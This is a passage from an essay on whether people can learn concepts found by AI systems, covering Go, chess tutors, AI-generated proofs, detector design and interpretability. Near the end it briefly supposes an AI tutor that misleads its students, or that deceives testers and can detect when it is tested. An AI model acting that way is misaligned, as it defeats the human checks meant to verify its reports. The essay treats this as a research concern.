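Neither measure tests whether players know why the new moves work. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, told an interviewer that professionals used to replay games together and discuss which moves were mistakes. He said this had become almost meaningless, because a program shows how much each move changes the chance of winning. Programs find mistakes faster and more reliably, but a winning percentage doesn't include the reasons that players had to give one another in those discussions.

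### A strategy that outlasted its machines

Professional players had years to study, and nobody can rerun the history of Go without AlphaGo. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a small game in which the researchers could control who learned from whom. The 1,155 participants moved through networks of positions joined by links, and each link added or subtracted points. A player had ten moves and could see only the links leading out of the current position.

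The obvious strategy of taking the largest reward available each time earns at most ten rewards of 200, or 2,000 points. A better strategy accepts three losses of 50 early on to reach a part of the network with rewards of 400. Seven of those rewards, minus the losses, total 2,650 points. The researchers expected few people to discover this strategy, because people dislike losses and tend not to look far ahead.

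The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three players in the first generation were programs that had learned the game by trial and error in about five minutes. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and tried for themselves. They never played the same network twice, so they could not succeed by memorizing a route.

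In the groups without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 groups that began with machines, people used it in every generation, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, it died out. When the researchers asked the human players in the machine groups to write down how they played, between 30 and 50 percent in each generation mentioned the strategy. The next generation never saw these notes, so people had worked out the idea by watching.

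This is better evidence of understanding than the Go studies provide. Someone who writes that it helps to take losses early has stated the principle and could probably predict that the strategy would fail if the large rewards disappeared. But the principle fits in one sentence, which makes it much easier to learn than how AlphaZero uses a bishop. The researchers had also adjusted the game until it worked. In pilot versions, people either found the best strategy without help or couldn't pass it on because it needed a long, exact sequence of moves.

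Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people will adopt and keep a machine's discovery if it is hard enough that they would rarely find it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and teach, and visibly better than what they already do. A computer simulation gave similar results, but machines made no lasting difference when learners chose at random whom to copy. Go met all three conditions after 2017, since the programs displayed the chance of winning for every move.

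Their contrasting example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They note that its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold, and classify these discoveries as unlearnable. The observation is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn them. Nobody had tried to teach people AlphaFold's knowledge in an experiment like this one, and biologists who can get a prediction whenever they need one have little reason to learn how to predict the shapes themselves.

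### Chess programs that explain their moves

Players might learn more if the program told them what it was doing. Researchers built two such systems in 2026, but neither study tested whether people learned anything they could use later without the explanations.

Cui and colleagues had a language model describe a chess program's plan for a puzzle, including what to do against the opponent's three strongest replies. They tested the descriptions on 30 university students, using puzzles from a chess book for children. The scores below are estimates of the student's chance of winning at the end of the puzzle. In the first row, the opponent always made the best move. In the second row, the researchers tried three good replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled worst.

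| Opponent's reply | No description | Language model's text | Book's text | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0.452 | 0.604 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| Hardest of three | 0.437 | 0.513 | 0.531 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text clearly helped. The language model's text worked better when the opponent did what the program predicted, and the human-written text worked slightly better when the opponent did something else. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a good explanation should prepare you for a change in conditions.

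However, the students could see the descriptions while they played, and they never had to solve a new puzzle on their own afterwards. The experiment therefore tested whether they could follow advice about a particular puzzle. Cui and colleagues also tried giving players only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork", but the players in this test were all language models. The stronger of the two models did no better with the names than without them, so knowing which concept applies apparently doesn't help much without knowing how to use it.

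The second system, QUEEN, chooses its own moves and explains them. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to the internal layers of a strong chess network. They first trained the language model to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a given square. Then they had it write explanations of the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, combined these into an explanation of the current position, and trained it on the result. After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to a typical grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale.

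QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its play. When Bhaskar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the explanations from 1 to 5, they scored 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly and describing what each move achieves. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations 3.61, though it may have overrated them. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move was sound 91.6 percent of the time, but the whole supporting line was free of mistakes only 68.8 percent of the time. So in more than a fifth of the puzzles, a student would have got a good move with a faulty justification, and only a fairly strong player would notice.

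## What have mathematicians and scientists learned from machine discoveries?

A student who learns chess from QUEEN may get a sound move with a faulty reason. Mathematicians have almost the opposite problem. A computer can check every step of a proof found by an AI model, and people may still learn nothing from it except that the theorem is true. Digestion is the work of turning a correct but opaque result into one that people can explain, teach and reuse. It may give them a new fact, a new link between known ideas, or a new concept. In 2026 mathematicians got many facts and some links, but so far hardly any concepts.

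### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis by imagining that each number x is prime with probability 1/ln x. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected from these probabilities by not much more than √n. There are about 10³⁸ primes up to 10⁴⁰, and the error would be around 10²⁰.

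The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only requires the error to be at most about n to some fixed power below 1. Nobody had proved this for any such power until October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released a proof for 7/8 along with hundreds of other results. A power of 7/8 allows an error of around 10³⁵ in the same example. Mathematicians usually state both hypotheses in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros control the error. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have real part ½. OpenAI's theorem is that none of them has a real part above 7/8.

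The proof works with the Möbius function, which is 1 for a product of an even number of different primes (such as 6), −1 for an odd number (such as 30), and 0 for any number divisible by the square of a prime (such as 12). If the 1s and −1s cancel well enough in long sums, the zeta function can't have zeros too far to the right. This cancellation is hard to prove because the values depend on how each number factors. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of what was new in OpenAI's release, outlines the proof's approach. In a number system that includes the cube roots of 1, an identity absorbs the Möbius function into quantities called cubic Gauss sums. These are also the coefficients of a highly symmetric function, the cubic theta function. Its symmetry gives a second way to write the same average, and in that form a known inequality is strong enough to bound it.

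Mathematicians already had all these pieces, but *What the Machine Invented* found no earlier use of this symmetry to bound sums of the Möbius function, so the link seems to be new. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but that this one needed none. Alexander Dunn, a Georgia Tech mathematician whose techniques the proof uses, called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

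Other papers have already changed parts of the argument. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) splits it into two stages and improves the bound. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026) replaces the cubic sums with quartic ones and gets a shorter, more readable proof, although its bound is only 599/600. People who can change part of a proof and work out what follows have some explanatory understanding of it.

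Mathematicians can also use the theorem without understanding its proof. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 theorem, without examining its proof, and derives an upper bound on a constant that is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Six weeks after OpenAI's release, the proof of the full hypothesis made both 7/8 and 0.13963 obsolete as results about the zeta function, but the link between the Möbius function and the cubic theta function is still worth knowing.

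### What Tao added to a formula

A polynomial map in three dimensions turns three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication. Suppose that nearby inputs always give different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture said that any two different inputs must then give different outputs, even if they are far apart. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

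(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check that the map sends (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−¼, 0, 0). It takes only a little longer to check that nearby inputs never give the same output, by showing that an expression called the Jacobian is constant. For a typical map of this kind, the Jacobian has about 1,300 terms besides the constant. Here they all cancel, and it isn't clear from the formula why they do.

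Within days, other mathematicians had explained the example geometrically. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao gave a more elementary account that starts from multiplying polynomials. Take a linear polynomial L = au + bv and a quadratic one, Q = cu² + duv + ev². Their product is a cubic, but the same cubic can come from different pairs. For example,

u²v − ¼v³ = v(u − ½v)(u + ½v),

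and any of the three factors can be L, with the other two making up Q. So multiplication can send three different pairs to the same cubic. But if L and Q have no root in common, changing them slightly moves their roots only slightly, and you can still tell which root belongs to L. Nearby pairs therefore give different cubics, once you fix the scale so that nobody can double L and halve Q. The conjecture said that this combination was impossible.

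Tao still had to get down to three dimensions, because a pair has five coefficients and a cubic has four. He fixed the scale with one equation, which also keeps the roots apart, and kept only the cubics in which u²v has coefficient 1. The remaining pairs satisfy

a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

Polynomials in three free numbers describe all the solutions to these equations, so the set of solutions is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Writing the multiplication in terms of those three numbers gives the original formula, apart from trivial changes. The three inputs that give the same output correspond to the three factors of u²v − ¼v³.

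Tao showed by calculation that the solutions form a simple space, but he had no fully satisfactory explanation for why it is so simple. His account still explains much more than *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, which uses a scaling symmetry and two further conditions to show why certain terms appear in the formula but doesn't explain their coefficients. Fable's formula was new to mathematicians, and people then found the link to multiplying polynomials, though Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations.

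### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about polynomials in many yes-or-no variables. If such a polynomial has low degree, always lies between 0 and 1, and varies noticeably, then at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it.

This limits quantum computers, because the probability that one answers yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads the data. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, fill in its value, and repeat until the answer hardly depends on the rest. So a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

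Lean has checked the proof, and Aaronson reported that human experts have gone through it and understood it. They already knew what would follow if the conjecture was true, which made the result easy to absorb. It is too early to say whether they will use the proof's methods on other problems.

### What people can say about the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge announced his proof, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well they had been digested. The most digested was a readable proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down. The second, a similar result for fluids with friction, still needed a proper write-up, but its strategy was clear. A computer builds an approximate solution, and the proof then shows that an exact one lies nearby.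 The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last because it existed only as Lean code.

The Lean code was enough to establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the programs that checked the code have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". They could now drop the "if" without understanding the new proof.

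People can describe part of the strategy. Alpöge says it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem, counting the points on a curve. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated root at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each point is a tenfold root, there are at most 100 points. But for a root to repeat, the polynomial's derivatives must also be zero there, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the same way. Alpöge says the new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a symmetric function from one setting to another. He also admits that he knows little about some of this theory and that Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

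Others soon began shortening and explaining the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) list several versions.

| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code, November 20 | About 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Readable Lean edition by Luke Sernau and colleagues, November 25 | About 300,000 lines | Nothing |
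| Compact Lean edition by the same group | About 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, November 22 | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account, by November 30 | 73 pages | Steps that it lists |

Rubinstein's guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes, and two simpler estimates. This is progress, because people now know which statement they need to understand. But the guide derives the inequality from thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

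The shorter Lean versions show that most of the original proof was unnecessary. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge made little effort to keep it short and that his figure of 250,000 pages was a joke; the real length was about 60,000. Aaronson expected that mathematicians would probably need years to distill the ideas. The shortening went much faster than that, but removing unnecessary steps is easier than explaining the ones that remain.

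AI models also did much of this work. Claude, Codex and Gemini helped write Rubinstein's guide, and within ten days the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to many other number systems, assuming three published theorems. When only people did mathematics, extending a method was good evidence that somebody understood it. Such extensions are weaker evidence now that AI models can help produce them, and so are the new versions of the quasi-Riemann proof.

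The best candidate for a new idea came from an earlier, smaller result. Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to have real part ½ from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic wrote a concise version of the proof for experts, though the company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one, according to TechSpot. If he is right, people have learned more than a link from a machine's proof, though the idea may not become a concept that they use on other problems.

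### From proof to textbook

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides problem solving into five stages. The first three are generating a proof, verifying it, and writing it up so that others can follow it. In the fourth, other mathematicians digest and accept it. In the fifth, which Tao calls canonicalization, they find the right proof to replace the first one, state the result in its natural generality, connect it to neighboring results, and put it in textbooks. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI can help least.

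The Riemann hypothesis has passed the second stage and is partway through the third. The other three results have reached the fourth, since experts can explain most or all of each argument, but none has reached the fifth. Tao expects proofs to pile up between stages because AI speeds up the early stages most. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions, many with proofs that no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

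Better writing would help with the third stage, but Tao thinks a proof can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These signs, which Tao calls natural friction, show readers where to slow down and convey some of the tacit knowledge that proofs usually omit. Proofs written by AI models are often easy to read but hard to learn from, because they present easy and hard steps in the same smooth style, or explain trivial points at length and the new idea only briefly.

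Tao's main example is his own experience with the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain. They frustrated him when he was young, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through them. This is weak evidence that difficult writing helps, because it leaves out the students who gave up on Bourgain. More plausibly, readers need to know which steps are hard. An AI model could mark those steps and describe what it tried first, although Tao notes that the output of current models shows little about how they found a proof, and companies keep much of the models' inner workings secret.

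### Whether a proof has to give insight

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, the philosophers who called the Riemann proof an empty triumph, had made a similar argument in September about an AI result on fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes between proof in the logical sense, a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, and proof in the intelligible sense, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very long valid proof without understanding the main ideas. AI can now produce the first without the second, and De Toffoli and Duede think a genuine proof needs both.

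De Toffoli and Duede also argue that an ordinary proof gives you a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word, because you can in principle check it yourself. They admit that in practice mathematicians often trust one another's results. But nobody can read 17 million lines, so in this case everyone has to trust the software.

Their definition is stricter than ordinary usage. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof for the same reason, but they now generally call the theorem proved. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that a readable argument can be wrong. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, news also spread of a claimed 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. McBurnett reports that about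 ninety people using coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

People can also study a verified result they don't yet understand and work out why it is true. The Jacobian formula offered almost no insight when it appeared, but mathematicians could explain most of it within days. Without the formula, they might never have looked for a link to multiplying polynomials, since many of them believed the conjecture was true. De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want understanding, but "empty" is too strong a word for a result that shows them where to look for it.

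The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has written that proofs matter because they give understanding as well as certainty. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that by early December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for new explanations that show where a proof's ideas come from, as they have long done for solving open problems. That would give mathematicians more reason to do the slow work of explaining proofs.

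### Detectors that physicists had to simplify

Detectors for gravitational waves split a laser beam, send the halves along two arms several kilometers long, and bring them back together. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by far less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to search for better layouts. The program started from layouts full of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, simulated how well they would detect waves, and adjusted the settings to improve them. The physicists published more than 50 designs that outperformed planned next-generation detectors in simulations.

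Adhikari has said the first designs were too complicated for people to comprehend and had no sense of symmetry. The physicists made sense of them partly by removing whatever made no difference. In one design they found an extra ring, three kilometers long, where light circulates before it reaches the sensor. They realized that it probably used a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari thinks the idea could have made existing detectors 10 to 15 percent more sensitive from the start.

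The machine led physicists back to an idea from their own literature. They could explain the principles behind some of its designs, and they put all of them online so others could study the rest.

### A signal found inside a biological model

The physicists studied the detector program's designs rather than the program itself. Researchers have also learned by looking inside a trained model, as the proposal for microscope AI recommends. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on DNA, including the fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that it and Prima Mente had studied the model's internals and found that much of the useful information came from the lengths of the fragments.

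They tested this by building a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths and similar features, and it still worked on a separate group of patients. Researchers already used fragment lengths to look for cancer, but the link to Alzheimer's was new.

The test supports the link but doesn't explain it. DNA in a cell is wound around proteins, and enzymes mostly cut it in the gaps between them, so the fragments' lengths depend partly on which cells died and how. Alzheimer's may change either. To find out, biologists would have to compare fragments from different tissues, which they could do without using the model again.

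## Is the history a fair precedent for concepts found in models?

The pattern that Goodfire found in Pleiades was easy to understand because biologists already knew what fragment lengths were and how to measure them. The precedent argument also covers harder cases, where a model uses a distinction nobody has a word for. Its first three premises are mostly true: some concepts were once counterintuitive even to experts, many people now grasp them, and notation, tools and training brought this about. The fourth premise is that the concepts in superhuman models are similar to these in the respects that matter. That is probably true of some machine-learned concepts and false of others, and nobody knows the proportions.

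### What the first three premises support

Able people found the old concepts absurd partly because of their education. Chinese officials had little trouble with negative numbers, but Cardano struggled with them because he had learned from Euclid what a number was supposed to be. Chess players' training may hinder them in the same way. Schut and colleagues point out that players learn three golden rules for the opening (control the center, develop your pieces, bring your king to safety), whereas AlphaZero taught itself and seems to have no such habits. Some of its ideas may seem strange only to people with a chess education, and that kind of strangeness is probably easier to overcome than the kind anyone would feel.

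Whether many people now grasp the old concepts depends on what counts as grasping them. Schoolchildren have working mastery of negative numbers, and trained people can explain many results about complex numbers, hyperbolic triangles or quantum dots. Intuitive understanding is much patchier, and not even experts can explain the basic rules of quantum mechanics. The history is therefore a precedent for working mastery and for explaining many results, mostly after years of training. It gives less reason to expect that people will come to understand a machine's concepts intuitively.

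The best evidence for the third premise comes from modern experiments. For example, many more people could solve medical test problems when these were stated in counts instead of probabilities, with no change in anyone's brain. But new notation doesn't always help, as the trial of Dirac's notation in schools showed. The premise also leaves out interpretations, such as the plane for complex numbers and the disc for hyperbolic geometry. Nobody can produce such interpretations on demand, as physicists know from quantum mechanics.

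### Concepts that a person thought of first

The fourth premise faces several objections, and the most basic is about selection. Every concept in the history first occurred to a person, which proves that at least one human mind could hold it, but we have no such proof for a concept found in a network.

The history is also a list of successes. If someone in 1750 had a brilliant idea that nobody else could follow, it was probably lost when they died. Mochizuki's theory may be a current example of such an idea, though it may also just be wrong. We would rarely hear of concepts that nobody else could learn, so the fact that all the famous counterintuitive concepts turned out to be learnable is weak evidence that people can learn new ones from models.

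Della Corte (2026), in *All the math we will not see*, gives a reason to expect machine concepts to be different from human ones. He says mathematics comes from existing mathematics, stimuli from the world (such as spatial intuition and practical needs), and the mathematician's own inner work. A mathematician knows a tiny part of existing mathematics but gets a great deal from the world, while today's models draw on far more of the existing mathematics and get almost nothing from the world directly. If models ever produce new paradigms, he expects the resulting mathematics to be their own. This could also make it harder for people to learn, because the interpretations that worked in the past relied on shared experience, such as the experience of turning around that lets people understand i as a quarter turn.

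However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had not trained on any human games. A method that did not start from human labels also found several patterns that people could interpret. Very different learners may need some of the same concepts for the same task. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts should overlap with ours even more than AlphaZero's do.

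Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, warn that such findings may reflect how people search. Researchers usually pick a human concept, such as refusal or sentiment, and look for it in the model. Even when they start without labels, they tend to count a method as successful if they can name what it finds. Such a sample can show that a network contains familiar concepts, but not how much of the network is unfamiliar.

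A better reply to the selection objection is that nobody put human concepts into hydrogen either. Physicists studied the light that hydrogen gives off until they had formed concepts that fitted it. People could study a model in the same way. They would not have to copy the model's concept into their heads, only form one of their own that captures what the model has noticed. But hydrogen turned out to be simple. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that the formula

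λ = 364.6 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometers

gives its four best-known visible wavelengths when n is 3, 4, 5 and 6. What a network has learned may have no such formula.

### When the advantage lies in small corrections

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) thinks that short summaries miss what makes neural networks work well. His example is identifying top quarks. A top quark decays almost immediately, usually into a bottom quark and a W boson, which also decays. Physicists see only the resulting spray of particles and have to distinguish it from similar sprays with other causes. Traditionally, they use what they know about top quarks, for instance by looking for signs of the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated collisions, with none of this knowledge built in, does significantly better.

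Physicists can try to explain the network's success by extracting a few simple quantities from it. But according to Schwartz, the network always does better than those quantities alone. That margin is the reason to use a network, and he expects it to grow.

A made-up example shows how such a margin can resist summary. Suppose you have to sort sprays into two equally common kinds. One strong clue differs between the kinds by two standard deviations on average, with the usual bell-shaped variation, so you can get 84.1 percent right by using it alone. There are also 10,000 independent clues, each a hundred times weaker. To combine the strengths of independent clues, you square them, add the squares and take the square root:

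√(2² + 10,000 × 0.02²) = √8 = 2.83.

With all the clues, you would get 92.1 percent right, which halves your errors. But if you learned 100 of the weak clues, your score would rise only from 84.1 to 84.3 percent. Together, the weak clues are as informative as the strong one, but none is worth teaching on its own. They would also be hard to learn from experience, because you would need about 20,000 examples of each kind to notice that any one clue is real.

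None of the old concepts was like those found in models. Brahmagupta's rules for signs take a few lines to state, and a student who knows them can work out the rest.

Still, a long description may become short in a better language. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, recall that physicists usually needed weeks to understand the quantum experiments that Krenn's early programs designed. In 2021 his group introduced Theseus, a program that represents an experiment as a graph (points joined by lines) and removes unnecessary parts. They say people can usually understand its designs immediately. In one case, people saw why a design for entangling two-level quantum systems worked and extended it to systems with more levels. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shrank to less than a hundredth of its original length, so the length of a first version is a poor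 guide to how complicated something is.

People could also accept a summary that leaves something out. Astronomers understand the solar system even though they need a computer to predict exactly where Mercury will be next year. But the small corrections to Mercury's orbit follow from the same few laws as the orbit itself, while the 10,000 weak clues don't follow from any shared law.

Experiments can show how often networks resemble the made-up example. Researchers can build the best short summary they can and compare its score with the network's. If the two scores are close, anyone who understands the summary understands most of what the network has learned. The results are encouraging for the simple classifier based on fragment lengths but discouraging for top quarks.

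### The model as its own tutor

Physicists who wanted to learn Feynman diagrams could ask Freeman Dyson. People can likewise ask a language model questions, though they can't ask AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues want a language model to tutor people by setting tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. Researchers could also add words to the model's vocabulary for concepts that have no name, so that people and the model could discuss them. Such a tutor could teach far more people at once than Dyson could.

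Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether people learn from machine-written explanations. Participants had to choose the best first test for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. A good test rules out half the remaining parts, so three tests are enough to find one faulty part among eight. A program learned this strategy from examples, and language models put it into plain English. Of 144 participants, 40 practiced without explanations, 62 got the machine-written ones and 42 got short ones written by experts. All of them then worked on problems about new circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three.

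Yet language models acting as judges had preferred this system's explanations to handwritten ones that had helped people in earlier studies. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first problem, the experts' short explanations helped with circuits, while the machine-written ones did not. This finding was exploratory and the group was small. The language models were also much weaker than today's, which may well teach better. Still, the study is a good reason to judge a tutor by what its students can do rather than by how good its explanations sound.

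A tutor may also teach something false. In the study by Ai and colleagues, some of the highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, which was a critical mistake. The researchers could catch it because they knew the right strategy, but nobody would know the right strategy for a superhuman concept. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises a similar worry, that people might depend on AI both to produce theories and to explain them, with no obvious way out.

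The most direct way to detect a misleading AI tutor is to test its students on problems whose answers people can check without it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that scientists taught by an AI should be able to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before.

A tutor could pass, however, by teaching a sound rule that is not the one it uses itself. It could do this unintentionally because models, as Kim and colleagues note, have little insight into why they behave as they do. The students would learn something useful but still miss the source of the model's advantage. To catch this, they should predict what the model will do in new cases, especially those where the rule they learned and other plausible rules give different answers.

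Researchers could also change the model's internal activations during the lesson. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. If a chess tutor gave a weak pawn as its reason for a move, researchers could suppress the direction for weak pawns in its activations and see whether it still chose that move.

These checks are less reliable if the model is trying to deceive people and can detect when they are testing it. Kim and colleagues accept that tutoring depends on a cooperative model and that people should rely more on inspecting the model's internals when safety is at stake.

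### Months instead of centuries

Europeans took about 300 years to accept imaginary numbers. AI companies replace their models within months, so a model may be obsolete before people understand what they found in it. Carter writes in *The Legibility Problem* that new scientific frameworks used to take generations to win acceptance, and that AI systems could shorten this to years or months while people struggle to keep up.

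Much of the historical delay came from neglect, though, as with Wessel's paper on the complex plane, and had little to do with how fast people can learn. When mathematicians are paying attention, as they were when Fable found the Jacobian counterexample, they can explain a surprising result within days. Training people is harder to speed up. If a concept takes ten years of study to understand, few people will start before they know it is worth the effort.

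A concept can also remain in use after the model in which people found it is gone. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people kept using a machine's strategy for generations after the machines were gone. The next model may also have the same concept. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that increasingly capable models tend toward the same representation of reality, whatever their training. Researchers who corrected for the models' size found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, but the models still tended to represent the same things as most alike.

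The time objection is therefore most serious for concepts peculiar to one model. Someone learning about proteins can ignore these, but they matter for judging whether the current model is safe, and researchers have only a few months to study it.

### A handful of concepts or millions

The history covers a handful of concepts, while a large model may have millions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly two thirds of the directions were never active in their sample, which leaves about 12 million that were.

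A network has room for that many. The layer that the chess study mainly used has 16,384 dimensions, enough to fit more than 10¹⁷ directions, any two of which are within six degrees of perpendicular.

Pierucci and colleagues give a more abstract argument for the limits of description. Any description a person writes is finite, and all possible finite descriptions could be put in a numbered list. If a network had infinitely many internal states, and any set of those states counted as a property, there would be more properties than the list could cover. A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has only a finite number of states, N. But that still allows 2ᴺ properties, most of which have no short description.

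This is correct, but the same is true of the whole numbers. No list of finite descriptions covers every set of whole numbers, and nobody concludes that we can't understand arithmetic. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that most of these properties are arbitrary and that the network doesn't use them. They leave it to experiments to find out how many it does use.

One rough indication for chess comes from Schut and colleagues, who found that positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions of the layer, while positions from human games spanned 7,857. They treat these figures as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, which would give AlphaZero about 5 percent more. The proxy could easily be far off, because a direction within the shared dimensions may also represent something that no player has thought of.

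No one person has to learn everything, either. If a model had a million concepts worth learning and each took an expert a week, 20,000 experts could cover them in a year, at about fifty each. But the model can use all of its concepts together. If its advantage comes from weighing hundreds of them at once, experts who know fifty each will struggle to reproduce it, for the same reason that learning 100 weak clues barely improves the sorting of particles.

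### Krenn against Schwartz

In 2022 Mario Krenn and Matthew Schwartz disagreed in the same issue of a physics journal about whether people can always come to understand what a machine understands. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn and colleagues propose a test in which a person or a machine teaches a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If their explanations are equally good, the teacher has understood the theory. Krenn and colleagues believe a machine that truly understands an idea should always be able to explain it, even if the idea is far beyond what experts know now.

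Schwartz compares this to the saying that you don't understand something unless you can explain it to a child. He replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same mental capacity on the scale of evolution, so explaining something to a child isn't evidence that it can be explained between minds that differ much more. Nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, for example. He thinks physicists value symmetries and good notation partly because they make the laws easier for people to work with. Machines may have concepts that are more powerful than symmetry but that people may never be able to understand.

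If students learn a theory from a machine, as in the test that Krenn and colleagues propose, the machine evidently had something to teach. But it may have had something to teach even if they don't learn, because the fault may lie with the students or the teaching. The network that identifies top quarks has an ability that physicists want and lack, whether or not we choose to say that it "understands" what it can't explain.

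The comparison with cats doesn't settle the question either. Unlike cats, people can read, ask questions, write things down and define new terms. Schwartz also compared the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses in brains, and predicted that models would overtake us by the end of the decade. But a large network may have learned something simple, so its size doesn't show that people can't understand what it has learned.

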